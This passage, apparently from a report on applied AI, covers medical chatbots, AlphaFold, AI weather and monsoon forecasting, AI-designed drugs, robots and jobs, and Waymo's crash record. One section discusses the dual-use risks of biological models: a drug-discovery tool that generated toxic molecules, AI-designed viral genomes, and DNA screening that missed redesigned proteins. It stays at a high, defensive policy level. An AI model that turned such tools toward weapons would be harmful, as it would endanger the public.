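In these conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about two-thirds of the time, largely because people left out important symptoms. The models also tended to suggest several conditions, right and wrong, and people often picked the wrong one or forgot the right one. People left roughly half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room.

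Medical exam questions don't involve these steps. They contain all the relevant facts and few irrelevant ones, and they usually list the possible answers. A high score shows that a model can use a complete description, but a person at home has to produce that description and then judge the reply. Bean and colleagues found that neither exam scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted how well real people would do.

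The participants were healthy people acting out scenarios, and the models date from 2024, so newer ones may ask better questions. But the study helps explain why AI Consult is designed to read a record that a trained person has compiled and to give its advice to someone able to assess it.

### Could a smaller open model do the job?

Scribes appear to make clinicians' work more bearable, and AI Consult may help patients a little. Neither is dangerous in itself, since the software restricts what users can get from the model. Both contribute to frontier development, though Penda's fees add very little. At $0.04 per patient and 400,000 visits a year, they would total $16,000, of which perhaps $6,400 would go to frontier research, using the earlier estimate of 40 cents per dollar. A successful health project probably helps OpenAI more by attracting other customers than through the fees it pays.

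These products also improve when somebody releases a better model. Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that Penda can replace the model without rebuilding the tool. This would also let Penda switch to an open model running on its own computers.

The case for switching is fairly good, because AI Consult never needed the strongest model. Penda chose GPT-4o for its speed, and the trial suggests that persuading officers to act on good warnings matters more than improving the warnings. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Both outscored GPT-4o on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations marked against criteria written by doctors. GPT-4o scored 32%, the smaller open model about 42% and the larger one about 58%. The smaller one runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and the larger one on a single data-centre chip.

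Thomas Buckley and colleagues (2025) gave 70 difficult published cases to Llama 3.1, an open model with 405 billion parameters. Its suggestions included the right diagnosis in 70% of the cases, compared with 64% for GPT-4. This Llama model is too large for most clinics to run. Hanyin Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama model with only 13 billion parameters to write clinical notes, and over 90% of doctors' ratings of its notes were "acceptable" or better.

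These tests all used prepared material, and the Oxford study gives reason to distrust such scores. That concern applies less to AI Consult, where the open model would receive the same records and instructions as GPT-4o, but Penda would still have to check how often the open model raised false alarms. A scribe also needs speech recognition. OpenAI's open Whisper model can run locally, but Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found that about 1% of its transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences.

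Running a model locally might not save Penda money. Renting one chip all year at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour costs $13,000 to $26,000, about the same as the fees, and somebody has to maintain the system. In return, patients' records would stay within the organisation, and the model would change only when Penda chose, so a trial of one version would remain valid for as long as the clinics used that version.

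## Scientific prediction models and the hazards of narrow biology tools

Scribes and decision aids need a model that can handle ordinary language, but predicting a protein's shape or the start of the rains doesn't require one. Narrow systems have had some of their greatest successes with such problems. They can also pose a danger that a mammogram reader doesn't, because a model trained only on molecules or genomes might help someone make a weapon.

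### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Laboratories can read the amino acid sequence cheaply from DNA, but the shape is much harder to find. Hill and Stein (2026) write in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that working out one shape by experiment takes months to years and often costs $100,000 or more.

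AlphaFold 2, introduced in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. It first needs the sequences of related proteins from other species, aligned with the target's. Suppose position 20 is usually positively charged and position 75 negatively charged, but in the few species where position 20 is negative, position 75 is positive. The two positions are probably in contact, because a change in one seems to have required a matching change in the other.

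A network called the Evoformer extracts such patterns. It works on two tables, one for the lined-up sequences and one for every pair of positions in the chain, so a protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 pairs. The network uses each table to update the other. It also takes geometry into account. For example, if position 20 is close to 75, and 75 is close to 130, then 20 can't be far from 130. A second network, the structure module, uses the results to move each amino acid into place in three dimensions. AlphaFold then feeds its output back in and refines it over three cycles, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

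AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. This is its estimate of how well the prediction would match an experiment. The underlying measure takes the distances from one amino acid to its neighbours and checks how many the prediction got right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If an amino acid has 40 neighbours, and 20, 30, 36 and 40 of the distances meet those four limits, then

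score = (50% + 75% + 90% + 100%) ÷ 4 ≈ 79

During training, AlphaFold learned to predict this score for proteins with known shapes, so it can estimate the score for proteins whose shapes are unknown. Researchers usually treat a score above 90 as very reliable and one below 50 as a sign that the prediction is useless or that the scored part of the protein has no fixed shape. The score covers only an amino acid's surroundings, so two halves of a protein can each score well and still be in the wrong position relative to each other.

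The best evidence of accuracy comes from CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. Winners' average scores rarely exceeded 40 out of 100 up to 2016. AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020, about the level the assessors consider as good as an experiment. But Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experiments, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also tends to show a protein in its default state, while a drug designer may need to know its shape when a particular molecule is attached.

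### What AlphaFold changed in research

Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold, put 365,000 predicted protein structures in an online database in July 2021 and expanded it to more than 200 million a year later. Because the structures are free, using them adds nothing to the company's budget for general models. Millions of people have used the database, but the number of users doesn't measure whether it helped them discover more.

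Hill and Stein tested this by comparing two groups among some 570,000 well-documented proteins. Only about 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, and for those the predictions added little. For the rest, the predictions were the first detailed picture anyone had, so if they mattered, research on these proteins should have grown faster after 2021. Research on the two groups had grown at similar rates before then. Afterwards, new papers on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others, and by 35% to 40% by the end of the period in 2024. Papers on the unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes an unrelated cause less plausible.

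One of these proteins was Tmem81. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had found a protein on zebrafish eggs that was essential for sperm and egg to fuse, but did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure for Tmem81 led Pauli's team to suspect that it was one of three sperm proteins that together make this recognition possible, and the team confirmed this in the laboratory.

Laboratories kept publishing experimental protein structures at about the same rate as before, and many used AlphaFold's predictions to solve them faster. X-ray measurements of a protein are easier to interpret if the researcher has a similar shape to start from. By the end of the study, over half of the structures that were solved this way, with a reported starting shape and no similar known protein, had started from an AlphaFold prediction.

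Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, reported a bigger effect on experiments. They analysed five million papers, patents, clinical articles and structures, and found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures than a baseline of other structural biologists. This is hard to reconcile with Hill and Stein's finding of a flat total unless adopters already differed from other researchers. Adopters probably did differ, since another study cited by Hill and Stein found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. Google DeepMind supported their work, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in science*.

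The evidence of medical benefit is thinner. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers linked to AlphaFold were twice as likely as baseline papers to be cited in clinical articles. But researchers who adopted AlphaFold saw no increase in such citations, so some of them may have used it in work that clinicians would have cited anyway. Hill and Stein studied an early step in drug development, testing whether small molecules bind to a protein, and found no shift towards proteins whose structures were unknown before AlphaFold. Their estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many such tests secret. Hill and Stein suspect that biologists first have to establish what these proteins do in disease, which their structure alone does not show.

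### Forecasting the weather one step at a time

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them, a few minutes at a time. This takes a supercomputer. An AI model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next.

GraphCast, which Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes in the weather now and six hours ago at about a million points around the globe. Each point has 227 values, including the temperature, wind and humidity at 37 levels of the atmosphere. The model predicts the same values six hours ahead:

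weather in 6 hours = f(weather now, weather 6 hours ago)

The program then treats the prediction as the current weather and repeats the step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, which ran in less than a minute on a single AI chip. GraphCast beat the leading physical model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90% of 1,380 measures.

Errors accumulate over the 40 steps. The usual loss function also penalises large misses heavily, so if a storm could hit either of two cities, the safest prediction is a weak storm over both. Later models such as GenCast instead produce many separate forecasts, some with a strong storm over one city and some with it over the other. The forecaster can use these to estimate how likely each city is to be hit, but producing them takes much more computing.

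Forecasters still need physical weather models. AI models start from an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere, which forecasters produce by combining observations with a physical model, and most of their training data came from the same process. AI models have also done worse than ECMWF's physical model at predicting record-breaking heat, cold and wind, presumably because their training data contains nothing as extreme.

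### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

Low running costs matter most in countries that can't afford supercomputers. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) report that a forecast for tomorrow in a poor country is sometimes worse than a forecast for next week in a rich one. They tested how well AI models predict when continuous monsoon rain will begin locally in India. The timing matters to farmers because those who sow after a false start may lose their seedlings to the dry spell that follows.

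The researchers compared six AI models and ECMWF's physical model with the simplest available forecast, the monsoon's average onset date in past years. In India's core monsoon zone, most models' errors were about two days smaller than the simple forecast's up to 15 days ahead. Most lost their advantage beyond that, though ECMWF's model and GenCast kept some for about three weeks. Most forecasts also gave the onset a higher probability than the records justified.

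The AI models were not clearly more accurate than the physics-based models at forecasting the monsoon's onset. The monsoon arrives once a year, so the main test covered only six onsets, too few to rank the models. But because AI models need so little computing power to run, Masiwal and colleagues could also test several of them on the years 1965 to 1978, which were not in the training data. The University of Chicago, whose researchers led the evaluation, reports that one of the models, Google's NeuralGCM, can run on a single laptop. NeuralGCM is only partly a learned model, because it combines a neural network with a conventional physics-based core.

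In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers by text message. The forecasts combined two AI models, NeuralGCM and one from ECMWF, with historical rainfall records. That year was a good test, because the monsoon reached southern India very early and then stalled for more than two weeks. In forecasts that started on 20 May, both AI models had predicted the pause.

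It is less clear how much the farmers gained. Agri Times reports that in call-centre surveys in two states, 31% to 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions, such as when to sow or what to grow. But farmers change their plans every year, so without a comparison group the surveys can't show how many of these changes the forecast caused, or whether they raised incomes. Precision Development's *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India* describes a study in the state of Odisha that compared areas receiving voice calls and text messages with areas receiving only texts. This comparison can show whether adding calls helps, but not how much farmers gained from the forecast itself.

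Better evidence comes from a randomised trial of a different forecast, reported in *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024). The trial, in 250 Indian villages, used an accurate seasonal forecast from a German climate institute. Farmers who learned that the monsoon would come later than they expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on their crops. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (Innovation Commission, 2025) cites two less encouraging trials. In Colombia, messages about weather and prices seemed to cut labour costs by $103 per farmer, but with a wide margin of error. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, similar messages did not change farmers' behaviour.

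### Drugs that AI helped to design

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has gone further than any other drug discovered using AI both to find the target protein and to design the molecule. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is often fatal within a few years. Insilico first used AI to look for a protein whose activity might drive the scarring, and chose TNIK. It then used generative models to propose small molecules that would block it. People chose among the proposals, made the molecules and tested them in cells and animals. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. The first safety trial then tested the drug in 78 healthy volunteers.

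The next trial, a phase 2a study, randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports the results. Lung capacity here means the most air a patient can breathe out after a full breath.

| | Placebo | 60 mg once a day |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 18 |
| Average change in lung capacity | −20 ml | +98 ml |
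| 95% confidence interval | −116 to +76 ml | +11 to +186 ml |
| Patients with serious adverse events | 3 | 7 |

The improvement is striking because the disease normally only gets worse, but the two intervals overlap. A rough calculation from them gives a difference of about 119 ml, with a plausible range from just below zero to almost 250 ml. This was also the best of three doses in a trial designed mainly to test safety, and the best of several small groups usually looks better than it is. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common side effects that made patients stop treatment. The result justified a larger trial. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose in phase 3, the stage that normally decides whether regulators approve a drug.

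Insilico calls this the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. The claim depends on the word "generative", because zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that some people also describe as AI-designed, is further ahead. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports that it cleared the skin completely in 36.5% of patients in a phase 3 trial, compared with 13.9% for an existing drug, and that US and European regulators are reviewing it. However, its approval would be weak evidence about generative models, because the companies that discovered it relied heavily on physics-based simulations of how molecules bind, with machine learning in a supporting role.

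So far AI seems to have made the early stages of drug development faster, and perhaps produced safer molecules, without clearly making drugs more likely to work. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted the completed trials of AI-discovered drugs. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, where a drug first has to show signs of helping patients, 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about normal, though ten trials are too few to establish the success rate. Even if the early stages took no time, trials in people would still take years.

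### Why a narrow model can still be dangerous

Google DeepMind left viral proteins out of its AlphaFold database of predicted protein structures for safety reasons. AlphaFold can't converse or plan an attack, but its predictions might be useful to someone planning one. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert would need only a model with powerful biological abilities to cause a disaster, and that this could happen long before anyone builds a general intelligence.

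A model trained to predict how molecules affect the body can be used to design poisons as well as medicines. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug-discovery company reported that their software for finding medicines had generated, in under six hours, about 40,000 molecules predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, so they don't know how many of the new ones could be made or would be as toxic as predicted.

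Genome models raise a similar concern. In 2025 a team at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models from the Evo family to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. The team tested roughly 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Viruses of this kind may one day cure infections that antibiotics can't, and the team had kept viruses that infect humans out of the models' training data. But the experiment showed that a model with no general ability can design a whole working virus. Designing a virus that infects people would be harder, though nobody knows by how much.

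Jonas Sandbrink (2023) argued that a chatbot might help more people attempt an attack by explaining things they don't understand. Biological design tools, he argued, are of little use to beginners but might let an expert make something worse than anything in nature. The distinction is less clear now that a general model can operate specialised software for its user.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological AI tools in 2025. They rated each tool on how much it could help with misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it, and placed 13 in the group that most needs attention. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and modify them. The ratings are expert judgements, because nobody can responsibly test such a tool by building a weapon with it. Epoch AI found that only 3% of 375 biological models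 had any safeguards. Most of the others are presumably harmless, but few developers seem to have considered whether theirs needed any.

### Safeguards for biological models

A developer can leave sensitive data out of the training set. The makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded all viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model performed poorly on those viruses, as intended. But its weights are public, and James Black and colleagues (2025) found that further training could restore some of the missing ability. Results for filtered language models are more encouraging, since they resisted relearning for thousands of training steps. Excluding data also limits useful work, because a model trained without data on human viruses can't help anyone design a vaccine against them.

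A developer can avoid that drawback by restricting access, keeping the model on its own computers and letting approved researchers use it there. It can then also monitor requests and withdraw access. This works only if the model isn't already public. Scientists often object to restrictions because they want to check and build on each other's work. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without its code, more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, and the company released the code to academics six months later. Someone also has to decide who qualifies for access, and a small laboratory in a poor country may find it harder to prove its good intentions than a famous university.

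Screening DNA orders can catch dangerous designs whichever model produced them. Most laboratories buy DNA from specialised suppliers, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Members of an industry consortium have done both since 2009, but some suppliers do not take part. AI could weaken the comparison by producing dangerous designs that do not resemble the known sequences. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in 2025, entirely on computers, and found that some screening programs missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After their makers updated them, the programs caught on average 97% of the versions most likely to work.

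Screening looks the most valuable of these measures because it does not depend on thousands of model developers all behaving well. It is also relatively cheap, but it can't stop everything, and it does nothing about toxic chemicals, which need separate controls.

### Is laboratory skill the main barrier?

Many biologists think design matters less than these worries imply. A designed sequence is harmless until someone turns it into a living agent, and that takes practical skill, which people mostly learn by working beside someone who already has it. This view has some historical support. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Even the Stanford and Arc Institute team, experts working with harmless viruses, saw about 95% of their designs fail.

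A randomised trial from 2025 also supports it, though the trial tested chatbots rather than design tools. Active Site, a research organisation, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of practical biology tasks over eight weeks. Half could use leading language models, and the other half could use only the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second completed the core sequence of tasks. The first group did somewhat better on most of the individual steps, so the models may have helped a little. The trial used models from mid-2025, and OpenAI has since rated much stronger ones High for biology.

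The trial shows how hard laboratory work is for beginners. A narrow design tool would most help trained biologists, who face a lower barrier because they already have the skill the beginners lacked. The main safeguard is that very few of them want to do harm.

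## Robots and driverless vehicles in routine physical work

Laboratory work is hard to learn from a manual, partly because nobody has written down everything a skilled technician does. Economists similarly consider whether work can be written down when deciding which jobs a conventional machine can take over. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) call a task routine if a programmer could write explicit rules for a machine to do it. Fitting a windscreen at a fixed point on an assembly line and adding up a column of figures are both routine tasks. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks and make people more productive in non-routine ones, such as solving unfamiliar problems.

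How much precision or training a task requires does not determine whether it is routine. Cleaning a hotel room takes little training but is not routine, because every guest leaves a different mess. Autor and colleagues also counted driving through city traffic as non-routine. Driverless taxis now do it, because a model can learn from examples what no programmer could write as rules.

### What a robot does to the number of jobs

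*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which reduces the need for labour. It also lowers costs, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. Later, firms may create new tasks for people, such as maintaining robots.

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 chairs a week with 100 workers, pays each worker $500 a week and sells the chairs for $100 each. Robots then take over the cutting and sanding. The factory now needs only 60 workers per 1,000 chairs, and it lowers the price to $80.

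| Case | Chairs sold | Workers per 1,000 chairs | Workers employed | Wages as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robots | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Robots, and sales rise slightly | 1,100 | 60 | 66 | 38% |
| Robots, and sales rise a lot | 1,800 | 60 | 108 | 38% |
| Robots and new tasks, and sales rise by half | 1,500 | 70 | 105 | 44% |

Without new tasks, sales have to rise by two-thirds to keep all 100 people in work, which is a lot to expect from a 20% price cut. Wages make up a smaller share of revenue in every case with robots, even when the factory hires more people. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation always reduces labour's share of income, while new tasks raise it.

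Total employment also depends on what happens outside the factory. Customers may spend the money they save on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere, but competitors without robots may lose sales and dismiss staff. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Claire Lelarge found that French manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015 took on more workers, but their competitors shrank and employment across the industry fell. Studying only the firms that bought robots would therefore give too favourable a picture of the effect on jobs.

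### Industrial robots in the United States and Germany

The main studies compare whole regions to avoid that problem. Most of the robots they cover welded, painted or carried parts along a programmed path and learned nothing, so the studies are evidence about automating routine tasks without frontier AI.

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo studied American commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. If 20% of a zone's workers make cars, and the car industry adds ten robots per 1,000 workers, the zone's exposure is two robots per 1,000 workers. They used the number of robots adopted by the same industries in Europe, to avoid mistaking a purely American change for the effect of robots.

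According to MIT Sloan, the published study found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. That amounted to about 400,000 lost jobs. If roughly 60% of adults work, there are about 1,700 adults for every 1,000 workers, and 0.2% of those is 3.4 people, so each robot reduced national employment by about three jobs.

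The researchers checked that the most exposed zones were not already on a different path before 1990. They also separated the effect of robots from the effect of imports from China and Mexico. But car factories had far more robots than most workplaces, so other problems in car-making towns could still distort the estimate. The national figure also depends on assumptions about how much other regions gained from cheaper goods.

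German researchers used a similar method and found no net loss of jobs. *German Robots*, an early version of the work by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs. *Adjusting to Robots* (2018), which covers 1994 to 2014, found that growth in business services made up for the losses. Robots did not make workers already in manufacturing more likely to lose their jobs, and many moved to a different occupation with the same employer.

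Robots displaced factory workers in both countries, so the two results are closer than they first appear, but in Germany new jobs appeared outside factories. German unions and works councils, which represent a company's staff, can often negotiate retraining instead of dismissals. Germany also exports much of what it manufactures, so lower costs may have increased sales more there than in the United States, as in the third row of the table. Both explanations are plausible, but comparing regions within one country can't test them. Such a comparison also misses any effect that robots have on every region equally.

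Even in Germany some people lost out, mostly young people entering the labour force, according to Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*. A factory can keep its existing staff but stop hiring school-leavers, and those who take service jobs instead are not counted as job losses.

### Injuries and health

Robots often take over work that injures people. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues estimate that a typical difference in exposure to robots between American commuting zones (1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, according to EHS Today, 2024) is associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. An earlier version of the study found a 28% fall in injuries in manufacturing and no effect in industries with little exposure to robots.

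Robots plausibly reduce injuries, but the effect seems too large to come from robots alone. If every robot was in manufacturing, which employed about a tenth of American workers, there would be about 13 extra robots and 12 fewer injuries a year per 1,000 manufacturing workers, or nearly one injury avoided per robot. But the three or so workers a robot replaces would normally have had perhaps a quarter of an injury a year between them. Robots probably take the most dangerous jobs, which would explain part of the gap, but the areas more exposed to robots may also have changed in other ways, such as by losing their oldest plants.

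The same research found more drug- and alcohol-related deaths and more mental health problems in the American areas with the most exposure. In Germany, a similar rise in exposure reduced the physical intensity of work by 4% and disability by 5%, without a clear effect on mental health. This fits the employment results, in which German factory workers mostly kept a job, often a less strenuous one, while more Americans lost theirs.

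### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has too few care workers for its ageing population, so a robot in a nursing home is more likely to fill a vacancy than to take someone's job. Many of these robots contain little AI. They may help carers lift residents out of bed, help residents walk, or use sensors to alert staff when, for example, a resident gets up at night.

Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, estimated how robots affect staffing in Japanese care homes by using regional differences in robot subsidies. Simply comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, because well-run homes may be more likely to buy them. A home doesn't control the subsidies in its region. If subsidies affect staffing only by encouraging homes to buy robots, the staffing differences associated with them can be attributed to the robots.

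By this method, robots made it easier to keep staff and increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. They also lowered regular nurses' monthly wages, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a lighter workload. That may be right if the nurses worked fewer night shifts, but a nurse who needs the money might not welcome the change. The method would fail if the regions with the worst shortages offered the largest subsidies. According to Stanford University, a later version of the study appeared in a journal in August 2026. Its conclusions about staffing are much the same.

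*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, a second study, by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, followed individual homes over time and found that those that adopted robots employed more people and kept them longer, especially when they bought monitoring robots. These homes also used physical restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers, the sores that develop when someone lies in one position for too long. Robots may have helped by leaving staff more time for residents. ITIF (2024), a technology policy institute, reports that productivity and revenue rose by 2%.

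However, in a summary of the study, Lee and colleagues note that robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls. A frail person who can suddenly walk further may be more likely to fall. I Advance Senior Care points out that the sample was small. The pandemic also came between the two surveys, in early 2020 and 2022, and homes that coped well with it may also have been the ones with money for robots. Still, both studies suggest that robots help nursing homes keep staff, and neither found that robots replaced carers.

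### How a driverless car drives

A driverless car has to respond to whatever happens on the street, while a nursing-home sensor only has to detect a few kinds of event. The car responds in a cycle that repeats several times a second.

It starts by sensing what is around it. Cameras pick up colours, signs and signals. Radar measures how fast objects are moving. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return:

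distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

A pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has hit something 30 metres away. Neural networks combine these measurements into a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and speed.

The car then predicts what each object might do next. For a cyclist approaching a parked van, it might give a 95% probability that she stays close to the kerb and 5% that she swerves out. Finally, it compares possible plans for itself:

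expected cost of a plan = sum of (probability of each outcome × cost of that outcome)

Suppose the developers set the penalty for a collision at 1,000 and the penalty for waiting behind the cyclist at 3. Overtaking immediately has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so the car waits. Once she has passed the van, the probability of a swerve might fall to 0.1%, which reduces the expected penalty to 1, so the car overtakes. Real systems weigh many more outcomes, and some learn parts of the planning from recorded driving, but the cycle is broadly the same.

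### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The largest difference was at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026. The table shows how many injury crashes human drivers would have had over that distance and how many Waymo had, whoever was at fault.

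| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Across all crash types, including some not in the table, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. It had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 human drivers would have had. Waymo's count of these crashes could rise a little, because it counts a serious injury only once it has obtained the police report.

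The human figures come from police records and traffic counts for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy city centres have more crashes. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, which raises the human rate. Without that assumption, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

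An independent study reached a similar conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, covers crashes from 2021 to 2024. Driverless companies had to report even trivial contacts in those years, so counting every report would have made their cars look much worse than they were. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard.

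On that basis, Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Any bias in the test was probably against Waymo, because drivers often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report.

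The IIHS study also helps explain why rear-end crashes fell least. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often, because even a careful driver can do little about someone behind who isn't paying attention.

### Objections to the comparison

Critics point out that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. The average is the right comparison if the taxi replaces a random car trip, but not for a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober professional driver. Waymo has partly addressed the point about old cars in a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles, in which it had about 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models.

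The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless taxis often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk in a crash. This probably lowers the injury rate, but it can't explain the 93% fall in crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo also did not use freeways during the IIHS study, and freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police. Both comparisons also exclude human driving on freeways, so the results are still valid for city streets, but they don't measure how safe the cars are at higher speeds. Gizmodo reports that Waymo began driving on freeways in three areas only in November 2025.

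The record also reflects the work of remote staff, who can help a car that gets stuck. Gizmodo points out that companies disclose little about how often this happens. How often cars need help matters more when a company expands, because the cars might do worse if each remote worker had to look after more of them.

There is still too little data on deaths, as Philip Koopman, an engineer who has long studied the safety of self-driving vehicles, told The New Republic. About 36,640 people die on American roads each year, according to the same article. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so that is roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, or three over the distance Waymo has covered. Even if Waymo had been no safer than average, it would have had about a 5% chance of no deaths. In fact, its cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes, both in 2025. In January a speeding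 car hit a stopped, empty Waymo in San Francisco, and in September a motorcyclist ran into the back of one in Tempe, Arizona.

Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo, at its pace of driving at the time, would need about 20 years without a death to show that it matched human drivers. Waymo's total mileage more than doubled in the nine months to June 2026, so it should now take much less time. Until then, serious injuries are the best guide. Waymo's cars cause so few of them that they could be as deadly as human drivers only if an unusually large share of their serious crashes were fatal, which is possible but unlikely.

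A good average can also hide weaknesses in particular conditions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that matched crashes of automated vehicles with similar crashes of human-driven ones. Automated vehicles did better in most situations, but they crashed 5.25 times as often at dawn and dusk and nearly twice as often in turns. The study included cars with a person at the wheel, so the finding may not apply to current driverless taxis.

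Waymo's most obvious weakness so far is dealing with school buses. In 2025, American regulators began investigating reports of its cars passing stopped buses with their lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo updated the software on all affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after that date, and the regulator opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Crash statistics can't reveal this kind of fault unless a car hits someone, so regulators also need to look at dangerous behaviour that didn't cause a crash.

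All of these results are for Waymo. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that other driverless companies do not share their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Those rates may not match Waymo's. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, dragged a pedestrian about six metres after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, later closed the taxi service.

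### Robots that run on general models

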